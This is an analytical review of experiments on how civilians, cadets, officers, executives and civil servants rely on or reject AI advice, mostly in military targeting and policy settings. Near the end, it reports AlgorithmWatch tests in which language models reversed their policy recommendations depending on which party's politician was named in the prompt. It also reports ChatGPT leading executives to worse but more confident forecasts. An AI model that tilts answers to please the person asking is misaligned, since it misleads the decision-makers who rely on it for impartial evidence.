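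Participants first learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised five times with no time limit and found out after each attempt whether they were right. In ten further rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft, and some of the features were partly or wholly hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from a "team member" and could keep or change their answer.

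Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it was correct, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

The main measure was how often people changed their answer after receiving advice, which they did 23 percent of the time. They switched more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was supposedly well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing, perhaps because they expected even an unfinished algorithm to outperform a partly trained person. People who got every practice round right switched after 18 percent of AI recommendations, while those who got none right switched after more than 25 percent.

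Horowitz and Kahn defend testing the general public by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and that they had no reason to expect such people to do it differently from the public. That makes the study more relevant to a radar crew than to a general who reads the crew's reports. Cadets tested later were much better at the task than the public, which casts doubt on the assumption that the two groups would perform alike.

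### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to overestimate their understanding and rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to recognise when to doubt it. The prediction about people who know a little comes from the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with a little skill or knowledge often overrate what they have.

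They scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1. Two fifths of the score came from experience (such as programming or using AI applications), two fifths from familiarity (such as having read about AI in the news) and one fifth from a quiz about AI. With other characteristics held constant, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent at the lowest score, peaked at 25 percent and fell to 16 percent at the highest score. For familiarity alone, the figures were 19, 29 and 22 percent.

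The curve has the predicted shape, but its upper end is based on few people. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and three quarters of all participants scored below about 0.31 overall. In the fitted equation, a background score of *x* adds 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*² to the log-odds of switching. This amount is greatest when *x* is 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, so the falling part of the curve covers less than a quarter of the sample. The 16 percent figure appears to be for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the data, the equation gives about 19 percent, almost the same as for people who knew nothing.

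Changing an answer also doesn't prove over-reliance, because about half of the recommendations were correct and a switch could fix a mistake as easily as cause one. For people who had done badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn compared switches that corrected an error with switches that introduced one, which comes closer to measuring good judgement. Among those with the least AI background, only about half of these switches were corrections, roughly what blind switching would produce. The share rose with background to nearly 70 percent. People who knew more about AI therefore tended to choose better when to follow it, but this result does not suggest that people with a little knowledge chose worse than people with none.

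The experiment also didn't assign participants different levels of AI knowledge. People who follow AI news may differ from others in ways that remained after the analysis adjusted for age, sex, education and politics. A ministry that gives its leaders a half-day course on AI might reasonably worry about turning sceptics into overconfident beginners. The data make that risk plausible but don't show that a course would have this effect.

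### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. All were taking a compulsory course on international relations. The course director invited 529 cadets and offered those who finished the test a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's marks. The paper compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

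The analysis of mistakes used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. The rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI.

The adjusted rates are about double the raw ones, mostly because they count different trials. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved an AI, so there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The paper's raw percentages are out of 516, so they must include rounds in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The adjusted rates use only rounds with wrong advice. If those were half of the 516, the cadets made their 20 mistakes in about 258 rounds, which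 gives 8 percent before any adjustment.

| AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice, if these were half | about 8% | about 18% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
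| Share of rounds with correct advice, if these were half | about 89% | about 90% |

Either way, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the adjusted rates do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians). But the cadets' rate is based on only 20 mistakes, and it is much less clear that West Point caused the difference.

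The most serious problem is that the two groups differed in skill. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent, when chance would have given 50. Many civilians either hadn't learned the task or weren't trying very hard. Someone who is guessing loses nothing, on average, by taking advice that is right half the time, so some of what the paper calls automation bias may have been indifference or a sensible response to not knowing the answer. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. However, five rounds measure skill only roughly, and adjusting for a rough measure usually removes only part of a confounding effect.

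The civilians also answered three years before the cadets, in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is fair, but the second is harder to accept because by May 2025 many ordinary people had used chatbots and caught them making mistakes. That experience may have taught civilians some of the caution that the study attributes to cadets.

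Other differences between the cadets and the civilians could matter too. The civilians came from nine countries, and the adjustment did not account for country. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the civilians. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Those who did were volunteers answering a request from their own course director about a task related to their future work, so they had more reason to concentrate than people in a commercial survey panel.

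The cadets did hold different views about AI from civilians. They were more enthusiastic about its benefits and less likely to call it sinister, but also more worried about its dangers. Among civilians, those who thought that AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by 6.9 points. These views suit future officers, who should want to use AI without assuming that it is right. But opinions don't reliably predict behaviour. The students in Skitka's flight simulator underestimated their computer aid and still followed its wrong instructions.

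Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, while acknowledging that their design cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they averaged 0.41 on the AI background score, against 0.25 for the civilians. The paper takes this to mean that they were further along the earlier study's curve, towards good judgement. But the fitted equation in that study put the greatest reliance at about 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average. (The cadet study weighted the components of the score differently, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.)

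AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice in the combined sample of cadets and civilians, although the analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curved one. Still, if West Point did make its cadets more resistant to bad advice, the reason may be something other than lessons about AI, such as practice at recognising equipment or making quick decisions.

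### How often people reject good advice

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice (algorithm aversion) far more often than they followed wrong advice (automation bias). Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, a difference that was not significant. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

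The counts do not support such a strong conclusion. If the AI was right in half of the 516 trials with cadets, the cadets "rejected" its correct advice in 229 of about 258 cases, or 89 percent. But the cadets were good at this task, so the AI must have agreed with them in many of those cases. The paper defines following advice as changing one's answer to match it. By that definition, a cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The figure of 44.4 percent (229 of 516) therefore seems to include many trials in which the cadet and the AI already agreed.

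As a rough estimate, if the cadets' first answers in the easier rounds were wrong 23 percent of the time, as in practice, the AI would have offered a needed correction in about 59 of the 258 cases. Subtracting the 229 supposed rejections from 258 suggests that the cadets accepted about 29 of these corrections, or half. If the time limit had made them wrong 40 percent of the time, they would have accepted about 29 of 103, or 28 percent. In either case, they would have left much useful advice unused, but they would not have rejected nearly all of it.

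By the same subtraction, the advice caused 20 mistakes among the cadets and corrected about 29, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Among the civilians, it caused 143 mistakes and corrected only about 78, so they would have done better on these rounds without an adviser.

That is partly because the adviser was so poor. The researchers made it right about half the time to observe equal numbers of responses to good and bad advice. A cadet who knew this would have done best to ignore the adviser completely. Under-trust is a failure only when a system's advice is worth considering, and a system this inaccurate should fail military testing. The design works well for identifying people who can be misled by bad advice, but less well for identifying those who disregard good advice.

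An Australian study offers clearer evidence that people do not always use machine advice. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in the role of a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away, using a screen and mouse to control a weapon. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, filmed with volunteer actors, and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. The rules allowed shooting only after "positive identification for hostile intent".

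In one series of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin carrying either a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman carrying either a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software adds to video, and the researchers made some of these labels wrong. They compared how often trainees made the lawful decision with correct labels, wrong labels and no labels. The labels made no significant difference in either series, whether the footage was sharp or blurred.

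This result counts against both the hope that such software will prevent unlawful shootings and the fear that it will cause them. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees mostly relied on what they saw for themselves, and suggest that the briefing may have encouraged this by warning that labels could be wrong. Real users would presumably get a similar warning, but they would also expect a system the army had bought to be right most of the time.

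The trainees had plenty of room for improvement in the cabin scenes. They usually shot the stranger when he or she was holding a camera, and a correct label did not reliably stop them. If the published coefficients come from a standard logit model, which is usual for this kind of experiment, a score of *z* corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*). For sharp footage, the average score is 0.84, and it rises by 1.72 when the stranger has a rifle and falls by 1.72 when the stranger has a camera. That gives a 93 percent chance of a correct decision with the rifle and a 29 percent chance with the camera. In blurred footage, the chance of holding fire at the person with the camera was about 14 percent.

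With the phone and the gun, by contrast, trainees were right about 95 percent of the time. That left little room for correct labels to help. Wrong labels could have lowered accuracy, but they did not detectably do so, perhaps because people who can clearly see that someone is holding a phone give little weight to the label.

The sample was too small to rule out an effect of the labels. The 81 trainees made 972 decisions, which the researchers divided among four analyses. In the blurred cabin footage, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correct label runs from cutting the odds of a lawful decision by about a third to doubling them, compared with the average across the three label conditions. A doubling would matter to an army. The study shows that trainees did not follow the labels blindly, but the labels may still have had a moderate influence, helpful or harmful.

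### Strikes proposed by a machine

The study with the most realistic software is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They rebuilt the interface of an AI targeting system used in real operations and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the question was whether soldiers would defer more to AI intelligence because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because they worry about the machine's limits and about who would answer for a mistake.

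Participants were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from an AI system than when it came from an intelligence officer, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. Shereshevsky writes that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but notes that this is one study with clear limitations.

The abstract and Shereshevsky's summary give the direction of the effect but not its size. If each experiment divided about 1,000 people evenly between the two sources, a gap of roughly six percentage points would have been enough for statistical significance. A gap that small would interest a psychologist but make little difference to a commander reviewing a long list of targets. A gap of 30 points would mean officers were discarding much of what the system produced.

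Officers can prefer human intelligence to AI and still trust both too much. Suppose that 60 percent of the strikes proposed from each source deserved approval, and that officers approved 80 percent of those based on human intelligence and 70 percent of those based on AI. They would be more cautious about AI but would still approve too many of the strikes based on it. Comparing approval rates shows which source officers trust more, but judging whether they trust AI too much also requires knowing which strikes they should have refused.

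The extra caution when more civilians were at risk may well have been sound, since a more harmful mistake calls for a more reliable source. Calling this caution "aversion" implies that the machine deserved as much confidence as the human analyst. An officer who has worked with good analysts for years but has never seen the system's error rate has no particular reason to believe that.

Participants in all of these experiments knew that nobody would die and that researchers were watching them. Soldiers who have read about the controversy over military AI may be more careful in a study of it than at work. Some early press accounts described Israeli officers approving targets from a system called Lavender within seconds. That would be hard to reconcile with a general aversion to algorithms, but Kahn and colleagues think those accounts were probably wrong.

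### How descriptions and details change trust

A few words about an adviser can make people rely on it more. In the cadet study, participants changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. These figures combine human and AI advisers, and it made little difference to the cadets which kind they had. The civilians of the same age hardly responded to the description at all, switching in 11.7 and 11.4 percent of rounds. (The paper's summary tables put overall switching at 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, about twice the rates in its text, and the paper doesn't explain why. Both versions show cadets switching considerably less.)

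Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence, because the cadets responded to evidence about quality and paid little attention to whether the adviser was a machine. Responding to such evidence is sensible, but in this experiment the researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was correct, regardless of how the adviser was described. The well-tested adviser was therefore no more accurate than the one still in testing. The cadets had shown that they would trust a label, which helps them only if whoever wrote it was honest and competent. An officer who relies more on a system because the vendor calls it "extensively tested" is doing much the same thing, and that trust may be misplaced.

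In the full sample of 9,000, people whose trust in AI was above the median switched noticeably more often when the algorithm was described as well tested, while those below the median responded little to the description. If this also holds among officers, publishing a system's test results might do least to persuade those who most underuse it. People with perfect practice scores also responded to testing, switching after about 20 percent of recommendations from a well-tested AI and 16 percent from one still in testing, but after 24 percent from a well-tested human.

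The Israeli experiments varied how much detail participants received about the basis for a recommendation. More detail narrowed the gap between their responses to intelligence from AI and from humans. Shereshevsky says the extra detail "eliminated" the gap, but according to the abstract, explanations reduced the aversion to AI and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Both accounts could be right if the remaining gap was too small to detect, so it may not have been zero.

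More detailed explanations from the AI could lead officers to approve more strikes because the details show that the evidence is good, or because a longer and more technical display looks convincing. In the first case, officers would also reject more strikes when the details revealed a problem. A rise in approvals alone doesn't show which is happening, so explanations should not count as a proven remedy for over-trust until someone has tested them on bad recommendations as well as good ones.

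### Conditions missing from all four experiments

All four studies test how people respond to something a machine has told them. None measures omission errors, in which people miss something the machine failed to flag. The aircraft task could not measure them, because participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider their answer. This is a large gap, because Skitka's students missed many unannounced events when they had a computer aid. A cadet who is good at rejecting wrong labels may be no better than anyone else at finding a launcher that the machine has not labelled.

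The experiments were also too short for anyone to form a habit, so they probably understate the danger of complacency. The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, and the Australian trainees watched about four minutes of video. Someone who uses a system every day for a year, and finds it right nearly every time, has much more reason to stop checking. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review, which found that people make more errors of over-reliance when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. The aircraft task could not produce that kind of complacency, because its adviser was wrong half the time.

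The time pressure in these experiments was mild. Participants had seven seconds to identify each aircraft, but they did this only ten times. They were not under missile attack, short of sleep or facing a queue of several hundred other cases. The experiments give no basis for predicting whether exhausted people would accept whatever the system proposes because they cannot check it, or fall back on what they already believe.

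Participants in the experiments also made every decision alone. A commander usually receives a recommendation after an analyst, a lawyer and a planner have accepted it, and refusing it means overruling all of them. Junior staff face pressure from superiors who want the system used. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army could cause over-reliance by ordering its staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, even if no individual had any bias towards machines. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

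The advice in these studies was usually easy to understand and trace. In the aircraft task it was a sentence from a single adviser, and in the Australian clips it was a label beside an object that the trainee could see. The Israeli replica came closer to a real targeting system. But none of the studies reports testing a merged display in which several panels repeated the same outdated record. The Australian trainees could ignore a bad label because they could see the video. A commander who sees only an icon on a map cannot see the object itself, and so may not show the same independence.

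None of the studies set out to test senior leaders. The cadets averaged just under 23 years old. Kahn and colleagues chose them partly because many of the Army's future leaders will come from West Point, but the cadets will need decades to reach senior posts, and the researchers call for studies of mid- and late-career officers. In the aircraft task, people who did better in practice changed their answers less often, which hints at one way experience could matter. A general with 30 years of success may be just as reluctant to change his mind, which would protect him from bad recommendations but also lead him to reject good ones. Surveys at war colleges have reached older officers, but they asked how far officers would trust a machine and did not test how they respond to wrong advice.

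## Studies of senior officers, executives and civil officials

The US armed forces draw their generals and admirals from officers who attend war colleges. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed some of these officers in October 2023. He asked the officers, most of whom were between 36 and 55, how far they would trust various kinds of military AI. Studies of what senior people do with a machine's advice are rarer. The most useful come from business and the civil service, and their results conflict.

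### What war-college officers say they trust

The main survey in Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) used a conjoint design, in which respondents rate a series of invented products or policies whose features a computer picks at random. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can estimate how much each one affects the ratings. The design also makes it easier for officers to be candid, since they never have to say outright how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

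Lushenko's *Trust but verify* (2024), an earlier article on the survey, reports that nearly 100 officers rated nine scenarios each, giving more than 800 ratings. Every scenario described a large war in which the US Army adopts "a new AI-enabled military technology" against an equally strong enemy. The scenarios varied in nine features: platform (ground, air or space), purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, number of civilians killed, number of soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology. Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

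The effect of a feature is the average rating of all scenarios that have it, minus the average rating of those that have the baseline version. Technologies with maximum precision averaged 0.70 and those with moderate precision 0.59, so the effect of maximum precision is 0.11. That is a little less than half a step on the original five-point scale, where one step equals 0.25.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust (scale of 0 to 1) | Steps on the five-point scale |
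|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.20 |

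Civilian deaths affected officers' trust almost three times as much as any other factor in the table. Officers trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or fully manual operation. International regulation raised trust (the average was 0.67), and American regulation raised it almost as much (0.66), so officers seem to have wanted regulation of some kind. Neither the platform nor adoption by China or Russia made a clear difference.

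The smaller effects are less certain. Lushenko accepts results at the 10 percent significance level and compares more than 20 versions of features with their baselines, so about two would appear significant by chance even if no feature mattered. The effects of civilian deaths, precision and autonomy are too strong to attribute to chance.

Lushenko emphasises the officers' scepticism, and some of their written comments support him. "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," one wrote. Another wanted accuracy above 95 percent in any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. If a user should act only when the chance of being right exceeds *W* / (*W* + *R*), that officer was treating a wrongful strike as at least 19 times as bad as a missed opportunity. But the ratings were not especially low. They averaged around 0.65, or 3.6 out of 5, for several features, and 0.47,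 just below the midpoint, even for the technologies that killed the most civilians.

The survey is also doubtful evidence about advice to leaders. The 2026 paper presents it as a study of trust in AI for strategic decisions, while the 2024 article presents it as a study of working with AI on the battlefield. The scenario fits the second description better, because no one in it consults the technology about what to do. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, and suggests that anyone who disagrees could rerun the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

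Each scenario also told the officers how precise the technology was and how many civilians had died. A commander looking at a ranked list of targets has to decide how far to trust it before learning either. The ratings show what would earn these officers' trust if they had good information, which is useful to people who write test reports, but not whether the officers would notice a bad recommendation.

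Lushenko says his findings contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. But a survey of attitudes can't show whether they do so in practice, since the students in Skitka's study followed a computer aid even though they underrated it.

### Approving tools without trusting them

Lushenko ran a second experiment at the two colleges in the same month and reported it in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023). Four groups of officers read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A fifth group read a scenario without those details. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it.

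Strategic AI under human oversight was the version closest to a decision-support system. Officers' trust in it was 10.5 percent lower than in the fifth group, though the difference was significant in only one of two analyses. Trust fell by 18.8 percent when a machine oversaw the strategic decisions. Officers with more education trusted the technologies less, and those who worried about falling behind other countries trusted them more.

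Officers supported battlefield AI under machine oversight about 6.5 percent more than the fifth group supported its technology, and significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko thinks officers may feel obliged to support a kind of warfare that goes against their own preferences, because Army and Navy plans now depend on it.

In a survey of Americans by Sarah Kreps, Julie George, Lushenko and Adi Rao, described by PsyPost, civilians also supported AI technologies despite doubting them. Their reasons included fear of missing out, hope that later versions would be more trustworthy, and a belief that the benefits outweighed the risks.

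It can be sensible to support a tool without trusting it. A ship's captain might want a missile-defence system that fails one time in five, because the alternative is to have none. The problem arises when junior officers later take the captain's approval as a sign that the system is sound. The captain's doubts protect people only if they lead to tests or warnings.

### British and Finnish officers

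Lushenko suggests that senior British officers judge military AI by similar standards, citing a study by Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*. But that study is about technology, such as drugs or implants, that raises people's physical or mental abilities above normal. Miron and colleagues held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel on the importance of ethical principles such as informed consent, dignity and privacy. Someone's views on consenting to an implant are weak evidence of whether they would believe a computer's list of targets.

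The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) is more relevant. It draws on interviews with British defence practitioners, lawyers and people in charge of adopting AI. The researchers found concern about technical limits, legal responsibility and the role of private companies, and they expect AI to change how command posts work and how officers see their profession. Such interviews are useful for finding problems that survey questions would not have covered, but they can't show how often officers accept bad advice.

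In Finland, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on the General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025 about the ethical acceptability of AI in war. Acceptability is distinct from both trust and support, and an officer who considers a system entirely ethical might still misread its output.

### Executives forecasting a share price

Fortune cites a report by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services in which only 6 percent of companies fully trusted AI to run core business practices. That is a demanding standard, and a chief executive who would never let AI run the supply chain might still ask a chatbot for a forecast and believe it.

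In an experiment described in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2025, José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders, of the Swiss business school IMD, showed more than 300 managers and executives the recent share price of Nvidia, the chipmaker, and asked them to forecast its price a month later. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, while others consulted ChatGPT. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

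Participants who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts of Nvidia's share price by about $5 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2. The first forecasts had been too high on average, so the ChatGPT users became less accurate and the others more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more confident. The researchers suggest that the chatbot extrapolated from Nvidia's long rise and gave its users an impressive amount of detail, while colleagues brought caution and a range of opinions.

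This study provides some of the most direct evidence that an AI assistant can mislead experienced decision-makers, but it covers only one company's shares over a limited period. If Nvidia had risen faster, the same $5 increase in the forecasts would have counted as an improvement. Its shares mostly traded between $100 and $150 at the time and could easily move by 10 percent, or $10 to $15, in a month, which is more than the $7 difference between the groups. People who discuss a forecast also influence one another, so 300 participants provide less information than 300 independent forecasts would.

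In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which also included forecasting share prices, a chatbot slightly improved accuracy on questions with correct answers. The results may differ partly because Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who had a chatbot with people who had no adviser, while the executives without a chatbot talked with other executives. A chatbot could easily be better than no advice and worse than good colleagues. That would not explain why the executives' own forecasts got worse after they used the chatbot, but this might be because they forecast only one share, in an unusual period.

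The comparison with colleagues is probably the more realistic one for leaders. Generals and chief executives have plenty of people to consult, and time spent with an AI co-pilot may replace time spent with them.

### Civil servants and stereotyped advice

Researchers in public administration ran three experiments in the Netherlands on how people use predictions about employees. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm's prediction no more than the expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias.

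The second experiment, with 904 participants, produced the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from a machine or a person made no significant difference. The researchers call this tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype "selective adherence".

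Selective adherence can turn evenly distributed errors into biased decisions. Suppose an algorithm wrongly gives low scores to ten teachers from the majority group and ten from a minority. If a reviewer rejects six of the wrong scores for the majority but only three for the minority, four majority teachers and seven minority teachers are left with wrong scores. The reviewer, who was supposed to catch the algorithm's errors, has introduced the bias. A minister could introduce bias in a similar way by examining unwelcome advice closely and accepting advice that supports existing policy with little scrutiny.

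The third experiment is the most relevant here, because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. They showed no automation bias either, and no selective adherence. The researchers think a recent scandal had made the civil servants more careful. The Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm to score the risk of fraud, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits, and the government resigned over this in January 2021. If that explanation is right, officials can learn restraint from a well-publicised failure. But the participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between officials and the public.

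Most civil servants are not senior, and a school's decision about a teacher is far less consequential than a cabinet's decision about a war. The experiments also compared a machine with a human expert, so people could have trusted both too much without the researchers noticing.

### Does adding a person help?

The studies above test whether people follow AI advice. A commander might care more about whether a person and an AI make better decisions together than either would alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT published a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

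On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses appeared in decision-making tasks. Results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, though few experiments included them.

But the combinations also did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. Whether AI advice helps therefore depends on the alternative. If the law or politics requires a person to decide, as with an order to attack, the alternative is an unaided person, and the average result favours using AI. If an organisation could let the software decide, as it might when routing supply trucks, adding a person to approve each decision could make the results worse.

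The outcome also depended on who was better at the task. Adding AI improved people's performance when they were better than the AI, but adding people reduced the AI's accuracy when it was better. We would expect this if people judge advice reasonably well on subjects they know well, but poorly on subjects where the AI is more accurate. The result casts doubt on human approval as a safeguard as AI improves, because reviewers will have fewer errors to catch and more chances to overrule correct answers.

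Results differed greatly between the experiments behind this average, and few of them tested leaders. The comparison is slightly biased against the combinations, because the better of two measured scores tends to be inflated by chance. The experiments also used tasks with answers that could be scored, which is not true of many cabinet decisions.

The meta-analysis covered work published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it offers little evidence about current language models. Some later experiments fit its pattern, including the diagnosis trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors who used it. In a 2023 experiment with its own consultants, BCG found that when a task suited GPT-4, people's attempts to improve the model's output could make it worse. On a business problem chosen to mislead the model, consultants who used it did worse than those who worked without it. BCG blamed the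 model's persuasiveness, which made it hard to tell when a task didn't suit it. The tasks that GPT-4 got wrong in 2023 matter little now, but language models are still persuasive.

Other work since the meta-analysis suggests that how tasks are divided between people and software matters a great deal. In the successful Swedish breast-screening trial, software helped decide which scans needed one radiologist and which needed two, and the radiologists were not simply approving or rejecting its answer on every scan. Many command systems still have a person approve or reject the software's answer.

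### Ministers and their chatbots

Hardly anyone has measured how ministers use AI advice, and governments have disclosed little about it. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Germany and Switzerland, asked German ministries for the prompts that the chancellor and two ministers had typed into chatbots in their official roles. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his function as minister at all, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*

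Wildberger himself had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends an hour or two a day with chatbots, mainly Anthropic's Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot his ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three of its own, thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times. The two statements are compatible only if thinking about policy does not count as part of a minister's work. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär.

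Wildberger's method has some merit because he starts with his own ideas and reflects between rounds. Someone who reads the model's proposal first may never form an independent view. But five rounds with one agreeable model could leave him surer of his original idea without having tested it. He doesn't say how often he discards Claude's suggestions.

After a request from *New Scientist*, the British government published seven questions that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. He asked which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" meant and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Most of Kyle's questions could have gone to a search engine, but the one about small businesses concerned his own policy area, and an answer could shape his view of the problem. The published prompts don't show what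 he did with the answer.

Other leaders have described their own use of AI in interviews and speeches. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he quite often consulted ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that he had tried an AI tool on a pensions bill and found its suggestions, including the wording, astonishing. Politicians chose to tell these stories, and they have little reason to volunteer cases in which a chatbot misled them.

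Outsiders sometimes try to infer the use of AI from a policy's content. When the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers noticed that several chatbots suggested much the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch mentions the case but accepts that no one can prove a connection. The formula was based on dividing a country's trade surplus with the United States by its exports there, which is simple enough for a person to have thought of.

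More is known about the officials who write ministers' briefings. In the summer of 2025, Redbox, the British government's document tool, had more than 6,000 users who sent 30,000 messages a week, or about five each. This suggests occasional help rather than constant dependence, though the average can hide a few very heavy users. By October the government was winding Redbox down as departments moved to commercial products such as Microsoft's Copilot.

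Officials can unintentionally slant a briefing by following the common advice to add context to a prompt, such as the name of the minister who will read the answer. AlgorithmWatch tested this by asking language models which of several policies the evidence most strongly supported. In one case, replacing a politician from the centre-left SPD with one from the centre-right CDU reversed the answer, despite repeated instructions in the prompt to base it on evidence. The tests were small, and the models did not always behave this way. In some cases a model pointed out that it was being asked to support a particular view.

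This kind of slant is difficult for a minister to detect. The briefing arrives with an official's name on it and a statement that the evidence favours one option. The minister has no reason to suspect that a rival's name in the prompt would have produced the opposite statement. If two ministers from different parties brought such briefings to the same cabinet meeting, each could believe that the evidence supported them. Checking the facts might not reveal the slant, because every fact could be correct and the briefings could differ only in which facts they include.

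### Does seniority protect?

Senior officers report less trust in AI than junior ones do. In November 2023, Lushenko gave his conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets training at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the war-college officers had, and were more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets if it contributed a lot to the mission. They were a generation younger, so the survey can't show whether they will become more cautious with experience or keep their higher trust when they take command.

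The best evidence that experience changes behaviour comes from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*. In their experiments, people made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The weight they gave the advice is

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 110 has given the advice a weight of 10/40, or 0.25. Lay people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But in the last experiment, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

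Even an expert can lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. Suppose an expert and an algorithm are equally accurate and make independent errors. Giving the algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.5 reduces the expert's typical error by 29 percent, a weight of 0.2 reduces it by 18 percent, and a weight of zero leaves it unchanged. A weight near zero makes sense only if the expert is considerably more accurate than the algorithm.

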